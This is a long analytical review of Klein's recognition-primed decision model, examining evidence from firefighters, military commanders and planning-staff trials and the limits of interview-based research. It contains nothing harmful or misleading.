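In the model, commanders evaluate options serially, one at a time, which Klein and colleagues thought was essential under time pressure. A commander who compares four options on safety, speed, manpower and likely damage has to make sixteen judgements, and he may not know which option is best until he has made most of them. If he considers one option at a time, he has a course of action in mind from the start and can act on it if the roof begins to give way while he is still thinking.

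Klein and colleagues considered other ways of saving effort. In Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, a person drops every option that fails the most important criterion, then every option that fails the next, until only one is left. But he needs several options to start with, and he may stop before reaching a criterion that the last option fails. Satisficing fits the interviews better, but Klein and colleagues objected that Simon had not explained how people find a workable option without generating many. The objection is fair to the 1955 paper they cited, but Simon had since proposed recognition as the explanation in his work on chess.

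Klein and his colleagues mainly added a description of what the expert recognises. Simon's theory was that a familiar pattern brings a move to mind. In the RPD model, the commander recognises a whole type of situation and forms expectations from it, so he can discover that he has misidentified the situation when events don't match them.

### Three variants

In *Making Decisions in Natural Environments*, Klein (1997) divided the model into three variants. In the first, a simple match, the decision maker recognises the situation and carries out the typical action. Klein thought this was probably the most common. In the second, he is unsure what is going on, either from the start or because something has contradicted his expectations, so he has to diagnose the situation. In the third, he understands the situation but evaluates the action by mental simulation before carrying it out. The rescues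 of a driver from a crushed car and of a woman hanging from a highway overpass are examples of the third variant.

To diagnose a situation, the decision maker tries to build a story that accounts for what he has seen. If several explanations seem possible, he may build a story for each and judge which is the most plausible. Although he is comparing explanations rather than actions, generating several and testing each against the evidence is much like search. The model's contrast with search is therefore less sharp than it first appears, even if only one action comes to mind once he has settled on an explanation.

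Diagnosis by story-building can also go badly wrong. In 1973 an Israeli general had to decide what to do about a Libyan airliner flying where it should not have been. As Klein and colleagues tell it, he was at first willing to believe that the plane was off course. But then it seemed to prepare to land and instead fled west. He tried to imagine why an honest pilot would do this and couldn't, so he concluded that the flight was not legitimate and decided to force it down. It was a passenger flight that had lost its way, and more than a hundred people died.

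Klein and colleagues say that even in hindsight it is hard to name a better decision strategy. But a clear weakness in the general's reasoning was that he treated his failure to think of an innocent explanation as evidence that none existed. When a decision maker has never come across the true explanation, building stories from experience can make him more confident in the wrong one.

### The basement fire

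In another of the 1988 incidents, a captain led a crew into a house and found flames at the back of the first floor. They sprayed the flames, but the water didn't have its usual effect. The room was unusually hot and quiet. The captain had no idea what was wrong, but he ordered his men out, and the floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire had been in the basement below them. He credited his decision to a "sixth sense".

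Klein and colleagues thought the captain had responded to a mismatch between what he expected and what he found. From experience, he expected water to cool a fire and a very hot fire to be noisy. Neither expectation was met because the fire was burning underneath the floor. The captain's own description supports their interpretation. He said the fire "didn't react normally" and that the quiet bothered him most.

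The captain noticed only that the fire was not the kind he had taken it for. He didn't recognise the situation or predict the collapse by thinking ahead. Noticing the mismatch was enough because withdrawing is a sensible response to almost any fire that a crew doesn't understand. In a situation with no safe default, he would have known that something was wrong but not what to do about it.

Klein and colleagues found three mismatches like this one and counted them with the recognised situations. The decision seems to depend on experience, but counting them this way makes the model harder to refute, since it can explain a quick decision whether the situation looks familiar or strange. A better test would be to show experienced and inexperienced officers a fire that behaves oddly and see whether only the experienced ones notice.

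The 1988 study also contains two versions of the story, the researchers' short summary and the longer, less tidy account they collected. In the summary, the crew gets out and the floor collapses within a minute. In the longer account, given ten years after the fire, the captain had sent a man outside for a break, and the others thought he was missing. The captain was still inside looking for him when the floor of the next room fell in, and he jumped out of a window. The heat, the quiet and the order to leave are the same in both versions, and these are the details that matter for the model.

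### How far the interviews can be trusted

The captain's ten-year-old fire was unusual, since 19 of the 32 incidents had happened within the past year. *Distributed Decision Making in Wildland Firefighting* (Taynor, Klein and Thordsen, 1990) examined how delay affects such reports by comparing decisions that commanders were asked about during a forest fire, nearly all within two days, with others they were asked about three or five months later. Decisions in which the commander immediately recognised the problem and automatically knew what to do made up 38% of the first group and 23% of the second. The difference could be due to chance, or to different kinds of decision in the two groups, since the study didn't ask about the same decisions twice. If the delay caused it, people describe their decisions as more deliberate after waiting, and the delays in the 1988 study would have led it to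 undercount recognition.

Choosing unusual incidents probably also biased the study against the RPD model, because difficult cases should prompt more deliberation than ordinary ones. Klein and colleagues made this argument, and added that many of the decisions within these incidents were routine, so the sample wasn't limited to extreme cases.

More seriously, the percentage of recognised situations depends on what counts as a decision point. Klein and colleagues counted moments as decisions made by recognition even when the interviewers had to supply the alternative, and they don't say how many such cases there were. If there were, say, 60 and we left them out, recognition would fall from 81% to 70% of decision points (67 of 96), and deliberation would rise from 12% to 19%. If the researchers had included more trivial choices, recognition's share would have been higher than 81%.

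The number of comparisons the officers reported is more informative than the percentage, because adding or removing cases without a comparison doesn't change it. Apart from the pumping station incident, they deliberated between options only ten times in 29 difficult incidents, which is good evidence that conscious comparison was rare.

Klein and colleagues did not formally check whether different coders would classify the decisions the same way, because coding a single incident took three to seven hours. Instead, the other interviewer or a colleague criticised each analysis, and then the two lead researchers went over it again. They report 28 decision points with more than one option and 16 with a comparison in their discussion, but 29 and 18 in their tables. The differences are too small to matter, but a formal check might have caught them.

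Later studies did measure agreement between coders. Taynor and colleagues had two people independently code 18 of their 110 decision points. The two agreed 94% of the time on how the commander had chosen an option and 89% of the time on whether he had recognised the situation. If both had applied the "recognised" label at random to 68% of cases, the study's overall rate, they would have agreed on recognition about 56% of the time (0.68² + 0.32²). So 89% is well above chance, though 18 cases is a small sample.

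The officers were disappointed with the outcomes of five of the incidents. Because the researchers didn't score the decisions for correctness, we can't tell whether recognition led to those outcomes more or less often than deliberation did.

The main defence of the method is that the interviewers probed for deliberation first. They had expected officers to compare two options, so their own bias should have pushed the results in that direction. Even when they suggested options that an officer might have considered, he usually insisted that he hadn't. They also asked him to recall what he was seeing, hearing and thinking at the time, rather than simply asking why he had acted, because people tend to answer such questions with plausible theories about themselves.

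The officers may still have compared options without noticing. Klein and colleagues replied in 1993 that nobody can prove that something isn't happening, so the burden of proof is on those who believe in hidden comparisons. They also doubted that people could compare options analytically in less than a minute.

This is a reasonable answer to the view that the officers were scoring options on several criteria. It is weaker against Fine's suggestion of very fast calculation, which might take only a few seconds. Officers also can't directly observe the matching process in the RPD model, so the model needs evidence beyond their reports as much as its rivals do. In 1988 the researchers were more modest about what they had shown, writing that "we do not present our data as firm evidence supporting our model". They regarded the interviews as a source of hypotheses.

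### Replications in other occupations

Klein's research company repeated the work with other groups. The table gives the share of decisions that the researchers classified as recognition-primed, as Klein and colleagues reported it in 1993.

| People studied | Decision points | Recognition-primed |
|---|---|---|
| City fire commanders (1988 study) | 156 | 80% |
| City fire commanders, second study: experts | 48 | 58% |
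| City fire commanders, second study: novices | 33 | 46% |
| Wildland fire commanders | 110 | 51% |
| Tank platoon leaders | 55 | 42% |
| Design engineers | 51 | 60% |

The second study of city commanders found a much lower share of recognition-primed decisions than the first, partly because it left out routine decisions. But according to Taynor and colleagues, its commanders compared options at fewer than 12.5% of decision points, about as rarely as in the 1988 study. They deliberated more often about what was happening than about what to do. The researchers presumably no longer counted many decisions that involved deliberating about what was happening as recognition-primed, although Klein's later diagnosis variant would include at least some of them.

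In the wildland study, Taynor and colleagues followed 17 commanders, with a median of 24 years' experience, through a group of forest fires that eventually took about 4,000 people to fight. Two observers lived with the teams for eight days. The researchers coded separately how each commander understood the situation and how he chose an action. They counted a decision as recognition-primed only if the commander compared neither explanations nor options concurrently. By this definition, 56 of the 110 decision points (51%) were recognition-primed. Ignoring comparisons between explanations, as in the 1988 study, would have raised the figure to 61 (55%), so the stricter definition explains only a small part of the gap between 51% and 80%.

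Most of the gap comes from real comparisons between options, which these commanders made at 45% of decision points. They had more time than the city officers, with a median between five minutes and an hour per decision, and they had to coordinate with many other people. Still, 41 of the 54 decision points where a commander compared explanations or options also involved some recognition.

One commander made decisions both with and without deliberation within a short time. He had led 80 people down to a creek to escape an advancing fire. After they had rested, he saw them looking around anxiously and immediately ordered them to clear brush, which kept them busy and made room for their emergency shelters. He said he hadn't deliberated about it. He then spent several minutes deciding whether to stay there. The cliff above them had nothing on it to burn, but burning logs could roll off the top.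 He sent a scout downstream, learned of a better place, and moved his crews.

Taynor and colleagues also compared firefighting decisions with organisational ones, such as negotiating for resources or dealing with staff. Commanders compared options in 38% of the firefighting decisions and 61% of the organisational ones. The researchers attributed the difference to greater expertise in firefighting, since the commanders had started on the fire line and learned to manage people later. But organisational decisions often have to satisfy people with conflicting interests, which gives even experienced managers a reason to compare options. The study didn't measure expertise separately, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

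The evidence that experts rely on recognition more than novices is weaker than the table suggests. In the second city study, the difference was 12 percentage points. Even if every decision were independent of the others, the margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42/48 + 0.46 × 0.54/33) ≈ 0.22,

or 22 points. The true margin is wider, because each officer contributed several decisions. The tank platoon leaders had the lowest figure and were cadets in their first ten days of training, which fits the idea that recognition grows with experience. But they also did a different job from the other groups.

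Klein thought people should rely on recognition when they are experienced, time is short, conditions keep changing and goals are unclear. He thought they should compare options when they have to justify a choice, settle a disagreement, find the best option or deal with complicated calculations. Time pressure can't fully explain why people rely on recognition, because the design engineers had none and still relied on it more often than the wildland commanders did.

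Klein reports that officers on US Navy cruisers with the Aegis air-defence system compared options less than 5% of the time in real incidents, the most striking of the later results. He also cites supporting studies of airline crews in a simulator, British Army officers and naval electronic warfare technicians, but gives no percentages for them. These studies matter because other research groups ran them, whereas Klein's company ran all the studies in the table.

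These percentages measure how often people choose an action without comparing options, but people can also do that by following an order, acting out of habit or guessing. The stronger claim in the RPD model is that experience makes the first option a good one. Klein and his colleagues tested this in chess. To test it on fire officers, researchers would need to predict the action from the situation before the officer chose it. They can't yet do this with the model because it has no rule for measuring how well a situation matches a prototype or how large a mismatch must be before the officer notices. Gobet and Simon could test CHREST because they had specified what a chunk contains. To test the captain's sense that the house was too quiet, researchers would first have to specify how quiet a burning house should be.

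## Mental simulation as the check on a recognised option

In the RPD model, a commander with a few seconds to spare imagines carrying out the typical action before he orders it. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein defined mental simulation as consciously imagining people and objects and taking them through several changes, ending with a picture different from the first. The commander starts with the scene in front of him, imagines his crew's first step and what it would change, then does the same for each later step, looking for a point where the action would fail or put somebody in danger. If he finds one, he tries to repair the action before considering a different one.

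### Two rescues

One commander whom Klein and colleagues interviewed for the 1988 study had led a rescue squad to a car crash. The driver was unconscious and none of the doors would open. The firefighters were shouting for the Jaws of Life, a hydraulic tool for prising metal apart, which was the standard procedure. But the commander had noticed that the roof supports were broken, so his crew could push the roof off. He spent a few seconds imagining how they would lift the driver out, including the angle, where a sled would support his back, and how they would turn him. He went through it at least twice and found nothing wrong, and the plan worked when the crew carried it out.

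This case does not fit the model perfectly. The typical action was to use the Jaws of Life, and the commander apparently set it aside without finding a fault in it. His simulation explains why he trusted the second plan, lifting the driver out, but not why he preferred it to the first. He may have thought it would be quicker, which would mean that he compared the two plans.

The overpass rescue is a better example of considering one option at a time. A woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging, semi-conscious and face down, on a metal sign support. Two firefighters had climbed out to her and were holding her arms and legs. The commander considered four ways to secure her.

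1. The standard equipment was a Kingsley harness, which straps on from the front. He imagined turning her over to put it on and saw that this would endanger her and his crew. He thought that attaching it from behind would badly strain her back, so he rejected it.
2. The next standard choice, a Howd strap, also goes on from the front. He rejected it for the same reasons.
3. He tried to think of another way to use the Howd strap, but found none simple enough to talk his crew through.
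4. He remembered the ladder belt, which firefighters wear to clip themselves to a ladder. It would go on from behind, it had only one buckle, and a rope could connect it to the crew above. He ordered it.

All this happened within a minute of the commander's arrival. Once the ladder belt was on the woman, the crew tried to add a Howd strap so they could lift her, but she began to roll off the support while they struggled with it. Another crew, whose truck was blocking traffic, had raised a ladder underneath and said they were ready to catch her, so the commander had her guided down. Ladder belts are made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, and the woman was slender and "limp as a strand of spaghetti", so she slid out of the belt and fell into the arms of the crew below.

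Tests the next day confirmed the commander's judgement that the harness would have strained her back. His simulation of the belt went wrong because it left out her size and limpness. Imagining more steps would not have helped unless he had also thought about how tightly the belt would fit.

He also missed the option of tying a rope to her wrists to secure her and perhaps pull her up. Fire crews no longer thought of rope as a main rescue tool, and he realised only afterwards that his crew could have used it. Testing the belt more carefully would have revealed its weakness but might not have brought the rope to mind. The rope may also look better in hindsight because nobody had to rely on it.

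### Working out how a situation arose

People also use mental simulation to explain what has already happened. The commander at the laundry-chute fire saw smoke under the roof and pictured how the fire must have reached the top floor. Klein and colleagues report that everyone got out, though the fire gutted the building.

The commander simulates forward to work out what an action would do in the present situation, and backward to work out what led to a known result. Backward simulation is usually harder to check, because several histories can produce the same evidence. Smoke under a roof could also come from a fire that started in the attic, but the flames he had already seen in the chute made his explanation much more likely.

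A wrong explanation also makes the forward simulation based on it unreliable. A commander who thinks a basement fire is on the first floor won't see the danger, however carefully he imagines attacking it.

### Three moving parts and six steps

Klein and Crandall reviewed a collection of reported cases to find out how elaborate people's simulations are. Klein said they were not very elaborate and attributed this to the limits of working memory. In a passage of his book reproduced on Bookmate, he set the limit at "a maximum of three moving parts" and said that the simulation has to be completed in six steps. A moving part is anything that can change along the way, such as the height of a fire or the position of a crew. Collins, in *Gary Klein’s Sources of Power*, says simulations rarely use more than three factors, which is a safer claim than a strict maximum.

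A few extra parts make a simulation much harder if they affect one another. With n parts, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs that might interact, so three parts make three pairs but six make fifteen. The person may have to reconsider these pairs at every step.

The limit of six steps is less definite, because experienced people can treat a familiar sequence as one step. "Put the belt on her" might be one step for a commander and five for a recruit. The limit therefore doesn't measure how far ahead in time people can simulate, and a researcher could make many simulations fit it by dividing them up differently. People may also imagine more than they report. The deepest lines reported by Gobet's chess masters averaged nine plies, so six steps can't be a general limit on look-ahead, though chess players are helped by rules that define each step and a board that stays in view.

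### Explanations that are convincing but wrong

Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, looked for the causes of 25 poor decisions in his collection of cases. The most common cause by far was lack of experience, which makes people worse at seeing problems, judging urgency and telling whether an action is feasible. Fewer came from a lack of timely information. In the rest, the decision maker had the information he needed but explained away each clue that contradicted his view of the situation. Klein called this a "de minimus" explanation, following the sociologist Charles Perrow.

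Klein doesn't say how often people explained away similar clues and turned out to be right, so these cases can't show how risky the habit is. But dismissing clues one at a time can mislead people. If five independent clues each count two to one against an explanation, a person who considers them separately can dismiss each as a coincidence, even though together they count 32 to 1 against it. Klein thinks people lose track of how much they have explained away and keep patching a story until they have another to replace it.

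The best-known case of a convincing but wrong explanation occurred in July 1988, when the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from an airport that military jets also used. The crew identified it as an F-14 fighter. It flew towards them and didn't answer their warnings, as they would expect an attacker to do. Crew members reported that it was descending, although the ship's recordings later showed that it had been climbing. Navy investigators thought that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew took in the information.

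The display is another possible reason for the mistake about altitude. Klein (1993), in *Naturalistic Decision Making*, presented the shootdown as an example of "an uninformative interface". The display gave altitude as a number, so the crew had to compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. If they simply misread it, the captain may have reasoned sensibly from false information, and the case resembles the poor decisions that Klein blamed on missing information. Expectation and the display probably both contributed, since people who expect an attack are more likely to misread a number as a sign of one.

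Klein's remedy for overconfidence in a plan is the premortem, in which planners imagine that they have carried out their plan and it has failed, then explain why. This makes them look for ways the plan could fail instead of checking that it seems to work. He reports that premortems seem to reduce people's confidence in their original plan, which is useful if they were overconfident but doesn't establish that they end up with better plans.

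### How simulation differs from tree search

The table compares mental simulation with the kind of tree search that a chess program carries out.

| | Tree search | Mental simulation of an action |
|---|---|---|
| Lines followed | Several actions, each with several continuations | One action with one expected continuation |
| Size of a step | One legal move | A whole task, such as lifting the driver out |
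| Result | A score for each line | A judgement that the action will or won't work |
| After a poor result | Choose a line with a better score | Repair the action, or drop it and try another |

Simulating a few options takes much less work than searching a tree of possible actions. A commander who imagines four options for six steps each pictures 24 situations, while a tree with three candidates at every step contains 1,092 after six steps. He also doesn't need a common scale for safety, speed and damage, because he only asks whether the action is good enough.

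The main cost of following one continuation is that events may take another. If each of six steps has a 90% chance of going as he imagines, independently of the others, the whole sequence has a chance of only

0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53.

A commander can make up for this by watching what happens and changing his plan, so a rough simulation is safer when he can still change course. At the overpass, the woman survived because a second crew was in a position to catch her.

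Klein argued in 1997 that repairing an option is probably better than generating a large set and picking the best, because comparison selects an option without improving it. This is a good argument against comparing a fixed list, but a search procedure can also treat the repaired version as a new candidate, so repair and search are compatible. Simulation adds a reason to try one particular change, because the commander has just found the fault that needs fixing.

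By the definition used here, the overpass commander was searching, because he thought of several options and tested them on the spot. A commander who tests a single option is barely searching, and one who carries out the typical action without first imagining it is not searching. Klein and colleagues compared this evaluation to de Groot's progressive deepening, which is a form of search. But it is far from general search, because both the options and the predictions depend on knowledge of harnesses, fires and human bodies.

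Klein rejects the idea that people solve such problems by searching a problem space, because he says it leaves out the experience of noticing something they hadn't considered before or putting together a new approach. The ladder belt example partly supports him, because nobody could have given the commander a complete list of options in advance. However, a search doesn't need such a list. Newell and Simon described their chess player as searching even though he also discovered a new goal while analysing his position. Klein's objection works better as a complaint that search theories explain too little about where new options come from.

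### What the stories can't establish

An expert can judge a situation correctly but be mistaken about how he did it. Klein learned this from Michael Riley, the air-defence officer on the British destroyer HMS *Gloucester* near the end of the 1991 Gulf War. According to *Sources of Power*, Riley imagined himself in the place of the Iraqi missile crews, decided they would soon lose their chance to fire, and put his own crew on the highest alert. When a radar contact appeared off the coast, he immediately believed it was a Silkworm missile, although American A-6 aircraft flew at the same speed and looked the same on radar. About 44 seconds into the incident, another radar put the contact at 1,000 feet, lower than the A-6s flew. Riley shot it down, and it turned out to be a missile.

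Riley told the interviewers that he had recognised the missile within five seconds because it seemed to be accelerating. But the recording showed a constant speed, and he would have needed at least three radar sweeps, about four seconds apart, to detect any acceleration. Rob Ellis, a British defence researcher, suggested that ground clutter had hidden the low-flying missile for one sweep longer than it would have hidden an A-6. At 600 to 650 knots, the missile would then have appeared about 0.7 nautical miles farther out than Riley was used to, so it would have seemed to leave the coast very fast. Ellis's explanation fits the facts, but he constructed it after the event. Riley was also on alert and expecting a missile before he saw anything, which may have influenced him.

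Researchers could check Riley's account only because the ship had recorded its radar. The rescue commanders left no such record of what they imagined, or when. In a review of research on mechanical reasoning, Hegarty (2004) called such accounts anecdotal and subjective, but found more objective evidence from laboratory studies that people sometimes use mental simulation. Daniel Schwartz and Tamara Black asked people whether water would pour from a wide glass and a narrow one at the same angle. People usually got this wrong when asked directly, but did much better when they tilted an empty glass and imagined the water in it. This improvement is hard to explain if they only made up the simulation afterwards.

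Other experiments suggest that people don't always predict events by imagining them in order. *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports that people often predicted physical events in the wrong order. They also rated two events happening together as more likely than one of them alone. Counting outcomes over many imagined runs could not produce this error, because every run that contains both events also contains each one. The experiments used simple physical scenes rather than experts' own work, so the commanders may have done better. But someone who feels he has played an event through in his mind may have reached his answer in another way.

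Trickett, Trafton and Schunn (2009) avoided some of the problems of relying on memory by observing scientists as they responded to unexpected results. They looked for conceptual simulation, in which a person imagines a situation and plays out its implications. Observation can show when people seem to simulate, but measuring how much simulation improves their decisions requires a comparison with decisions made without it.

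Suppose that 80% of a commander's first ideas would work. His simulation approves 90% of the good ones, but also half of the bad ones. Of the ideas he approves,

(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 88%

will work, only eight percentage points more than if he had never checked. If only half of his first ideas were good, the same check would raise the figure from 50% to 64%. The better his recognition, the less such a check adds to his success rate, though it may still prevent a few disasters.

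Nobody can estimate these figures from rescue stories, because commanders carry out the options they approve and rarely learn whether a rejected one would have worked. The tests of the harness at the overpass were an exception. Collins is right to doubt that stories can reliably identify cause and effect. A training exercise could do better if researchers recorded each commander's first idea, let only some commanders think theirs through, and then tested the rejected ideas as well.

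## Military planning trials: one recognised plan against several compared plans

A rescue commander has seconds to check an idea, but a military staff usually has hours, and enough officers to work out several plans. In the US Army's formal procedure, the military decision-making process (MDMP), the staff develops several courses of action, usually three, and compares them before the commander chooses. *A Recognitional Planning Model* (Schmitt and Klein, 1999) proposed that planners should normally develop just one. In its recognition planning model (RPM), which applies the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model to a whole staff, the commander supplies the recognised option and the officers test it.

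If recognising one plan and checking it is enough, military staffs that stop comparing several plans should save time without producing worse plans. Researchers have tested this in a few trials, most of them small.

### The two procedures side by side

| MDMP step | What happens in the MDMP | What happens in the RPM |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Receipt of mission | An order arrives | The same, or the planners see for themselves that they need a plan |
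| 2. Mission analysis | The staff works out what the order requires, in 17 smaller steps | The commander and a few advisers identify the mission and think of a course of action at the same time |
| 3. Course of action development | The staff develops several courses of action | Part of the same phase, normally with one course of action |
| 4. Course of action analysis | The staff wargames each one against the enemy's most likely action | The staff works out the details of the one plan, then wargames it against several enemy actions |
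| 5. Comparison | The staff compares the results | No separate step |
| 6. Approval | The commander chooses | The commander made a tentative decision at the start, and it becomes the plan if it holds up |
| 7. Orders production | The staff writes the orders | The staff has been drafting them all along and now finishes them |

Wargaming means playing a plan through step by step, with friendly and enemy units taking turns. Schmitt and Klein regarded it as the staff's version of mental simulation.

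The RPM drops the comparison of several plans but keeps most of the analysis. The staff has to check whether it can supply the plan, whether it has enough transport and artillery, and whether success would fulfil the mission. It then divides the plan into tasks for each unit and works out the timing. The commander may leave this to his officers, but he should return for the wargame, which also lets the people who will carry out the plan rehearse it.

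### One task planned both ways

Suppose a brigade of a few thousand soldiers has to keep an enemy from reaching a town behind a river with two bridges.

Using the MDMP, the staff first analyses the order, the terrain and the enemy. It then develops three plans: defend the riverbank, defend the hills in front of the town, or let the first enemy units cross and attack them while the river divides their force. It wargames each plan against the attack it thinks most likely, over the northern bridge, and compares the plans on expected losses and risk to the town. The commander picks the third plan, and the staff writes the orders.

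Using the RPM, the commander looks at the map and thinks of the third plan straight away. He sketches it for a handful of officers, and the units under him get a copy so they can start their own planning. The supply officer finds that the attacking force will run short of fuel, so the planners station it closer to the river. They then wargame the plan against an attack over the northern bridge, the southern bridge and both. The southern attack would leave their force on the wrong side of a wood, so they prepare a second road. They would start again only if the whole idea failed.

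Both staffs ran three wargames. The MDMP staff learned which of three plans does best against one enemy action, and the RPM staff learned how well one plan works against three enemy actions. Testing all three plans against all three actions would take nine wargames. If a staff can run only three, the RPM is more useful when the commander's idea is probably sound and the enemy is hard to predict, while the MDMP is more useful when the enemy has few options and the commander is unsure what to do.

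Critics of the RPM worry that a staff will lose hours if its only plan fails late. Schmitt and Klein answer that developing one plan, rejecting it and starting a second still takes less time than fully developing and comparing several. Whether it does depends on how often plans fail. As with satisficing, a staff that tries plans one after another needs fewer than three on average if each has more than a one-in-three chance of working. But a staff with enough people can develop three plans at once in about the time needed for one. And if the deadline is fixed, a single late failure may be disastrous, even if such failures are rare.

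Schmitt and Klein say they never saw a plan fail outright in a wargame. They think the earlier analysis had already removed the bad ones. Staff officers may also be reluctant to defeat their own commander's idea, especially if the people who wrote the plan also play the enemy.

### What planning staffs actually do

Schmitt and Klein based the RPM on nine studies, mostly of Army, Navy and Marine Corps command posts. They report that most staffs ignore the formal procedures during operations, and even in exercises unless somebody is checking that they follow doctrine. Planners usually recognised the course of action they preferred very quickly. When the rules called for three options, staffs often added two inadequate ones, so the commander had no real choice.

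In one case, four officers in an Army division's planning cell had to change a plan already in use. They saw at once what needed changing and produced a short order in 35 minutes. They found and corrected inconsistencies in the plan as they wrote the order.

Schmitt and Klein don't say how many planning sessions they observed, or in how many the staff seriously compared several plans, so their paper supports the claim that such comparisons are rare but doesn't give a percentage. They also cite an earlier study of a Marine regiment in which the commander produced better options than his staff in a fraction of the time. This is a good reason to involve the commander early, but he could just as easily suggest three plans for the staff to compare.

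In *Beslutsprocesser i tidskritiska tillämpningar*, a presentation on decisions under time pressure, the Swedish Army officer and psychologist Peter Thunholm reports that only 2–9% of officers said they had made up their minds at the point the procedure prescribed. Between 15% and 50% had already decided while still going through the basic facts of the situation. Officers with a spontaneous decision style decided earliest, and those with a rational style waited longest.

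Many officers, then, made the formal comparison after they had already decided. It could still have been useful if it exposed a weakness or changed somebody's mind. To find out, a researcher would have to ask officers for their preferred plan before the comparison and count how many switched afterwards.

### Thunholm's Swedish experiments

Thunholm's interest in the problem came from his own career. According to the Swedish Defence University's *He wants to contribute to improving the work of the Armed Forces* (2021), he found that officers who used the planning methods he had learned in training never finished in time. The Swedish Army's procedure had 21 steps before the staff began writing orders. Officers had to describe at least two possible enemy actions and three fairly detailed plans of their own, then score the plans against a list of criteria.

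For his doctorate, Thunholm developed an alternative called Planning Under Time-pressure (PUT). It builds on the RPM, but he thought Schmitt and Klein relied too much on recognition. Thunholm (2000) pointed out in *Ett steg mot en föreskrivande modell för militärt taktiskt beslutsfattande* that real combat is rare, so even experienced officers are seldom experts at leading it. He also objected that the RPM does little to counter habitual thinking or groupthink, and that it treats what planners do as what they ought to do.

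PUT has three main stages, each of which answers one question.

1. What must we achieve? The commander interprets the order and draws the desired result on a map. If time allows, a separate group makes its own interpretation without seeing his.
2. How can we achieve it? The planners study the situation and sketch at least one solution, preferably several, in a few pen strokes. They don't yet ask whether the ideas are realistic. They also list what success will depend on, such as surprise.
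3. How shall we achieve it? The commander normally develops one idea into a full plan. The staff tests it against one or more enemy actions, preferably with an outsider playing the enemy and somebody assigned to question the plan. Orders cover only the first step, and the staff prepares the later decisions while the units carry it out.

PUT therefore includes a quick search for ideas before the commander commits to a plan. If it works as well as the older method, planners may not need to develop and score three detailed plans. That result wouldn't show that they can rely on the commander's first idea, because PUT encourages him to look for others.

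Thunholm planned two experiments to compare the Planning Under Time pressure (PUT) model with the army's procedure. The first, in autumn 2000, was to use about 30 army officers on a command course, each working alone. The second, in 2001, was to use whole staffs. *The Planning Under Time pressure model* (Thunholm, 2006) summarises the results.

| | Result with PUT, compared with the army's procedure |
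|---|---|
| Time to reach a decision | Significantly shorter |
| Quality of the decision, "objectively measured" | No average difference in the first study, higher in the second |
| Confidence in the decision | Higher |
| Time pressure the officers felt | Lower |
| Physical and psychological arousal | No difference |
| Rating as a method for realistic conditions | 5.1, against 2.7 for the army's procedure |

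The RPM's developers cite Thunholm's research as showing that the model increased planning tempo by about 20% and led to plans that were somewhat bolder and better suited to the situation. In his own summaries, Thunholm confirms that planning was faster but doesn't give the 20% figure. In the earlier one, he suggests that the model could save more than 25% of planning time, but as a judgement, not a measurement. Neither summary describes the plans as bolder. Originality was one of six criteria that Thunholm had proposed for judging decisions, so the claim about boldness may come from originality ratings, but the summaries don't include them.

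The finding of no difference in quality is also less precise than it sounds. If the first experiment compared two groups of 15 officers, the margin of error would be about

1.96 × √(1/15 + 1/15) ≈ 0.7

standard deviations. PUT could have made plans noticeably better or worse without the experiment detecting it. If each officer used both methods, the margin would probably be smaller. The better result in the second study makes a large loss of quality less likely.

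The experiments can't show which part of PUT saved the time. Thunholm had expected savings from developing only one plan, involving the commander more, drawing orders instead of writing them out, giving subordinates an early picture of the goal, and leaving later steps until after the first order. An army could adopt most of these changes and still compare three plans. A better test of the effect of comparing plans would give two groups the same procedure, except that only one group would develop and compare several full plans.

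Another set of Swedish experiments suggests that good plans depend heavily on how well the planners understand the situation. Jensen (2009), in *Sensemaking in military planning*, had teams of army captains spend up to six hours producing parts of a brigade order. She used video recordings to assess how the teams made sense of the situation, and military experts judged their plans. Across experiments with 16 and 8 teams, neither the amount of information nor the type of communication affected plan quality, but teams with a better sensemaking process produced better plans. This fits the RPD model's emphasis on understanding the situation. However, more capable teams may have been better at both sensemaking and planning, and the experiments didn't compare single-plan with multiple-plan methods.

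### The American trial

The US Army's Battle Command Battle Laboratory at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, tried the RPM for two weeks in 2003 with a single brigade staff made up of retired senior officers and serving officers. The staff trained for two days and then spent five days on exercises set around the Caspian Sea. They planned and carried out three offensive operations and spent another day planning a stability and support operation.

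The officers estimated that the RPM took at least 30% less time than the MDMP would have. Most liked it from the start, and several said it was what they already did. Some felt they had rushed through the mission analysis to get to the plan. The staff also kept using several MDMP tools, such as lists of tasks and assumptions.

The trial shows that a staff can learn the RPM in two days and use it to produce orders. The 30% time saving is the officers' own estimate. No second staff used the MDMP on the same tasks, so the trial can't show how much time the RPM saves or whether its plans were better or worse than the MDMP's would have been.

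### The case for comparing several plans

Major Michaele Hammel of the US Army defended the MDMP in *The 7-Step Model* (2004), while these trials were going on. She argued that it lets a staff of mixed experience break a large problem into manageable parts, with less risk of forgetting something important. A shared procedure also helps officers from different units work together without first agreeing on how to plan.

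Schmitt and Klein agree that a staff needs a common procedure, and offer the RPM as one. They think it can improve coordination because subordinate units learn the basic idea early and can start preparing. They also found that much of what planners had learned was often lost when they handed a finished plan to the people who had to carry it out. The RPM keeps the two groups together for longer. None of the trials tested this in a real headquarters with hundreds of staff, where coordination is hardest.

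Hammel's point about inexperience is stronger. The Army regularly promotes officers into jobs they haven't done before, and a new commander may have no reliable first idea. Supporters of the RPM reply that the commander is usually the most experienced person present and that the staff can propose a plan if he has none. Letting the commander lead also protects the unit from plans by inexperienced staff officers. But this doesn't help when the commander is inexperienced, and officers who only fill in the details of his plans get less practice in making their own. As Hammel notes, Klein accepts that deliberate methods help inexperienced people and can teach them to think a problem through.

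Requiring planners to compare several plans may also keep them from becoming attached to their first idea. Chess masters who saw a familiar mate often missed a shorter one, and commanders could make a similar mistake. Hammel adds that a commander with only one plan may have nothing to fall back on when events surprise him. In the RPM, the staff guards against surprise by wargaming the plan against several enemy actions, and it can suggest an alternative at any stage. The Fort Leavenworth staff also held a premortem in every round of planning, earlier and earlier as the trial went on.

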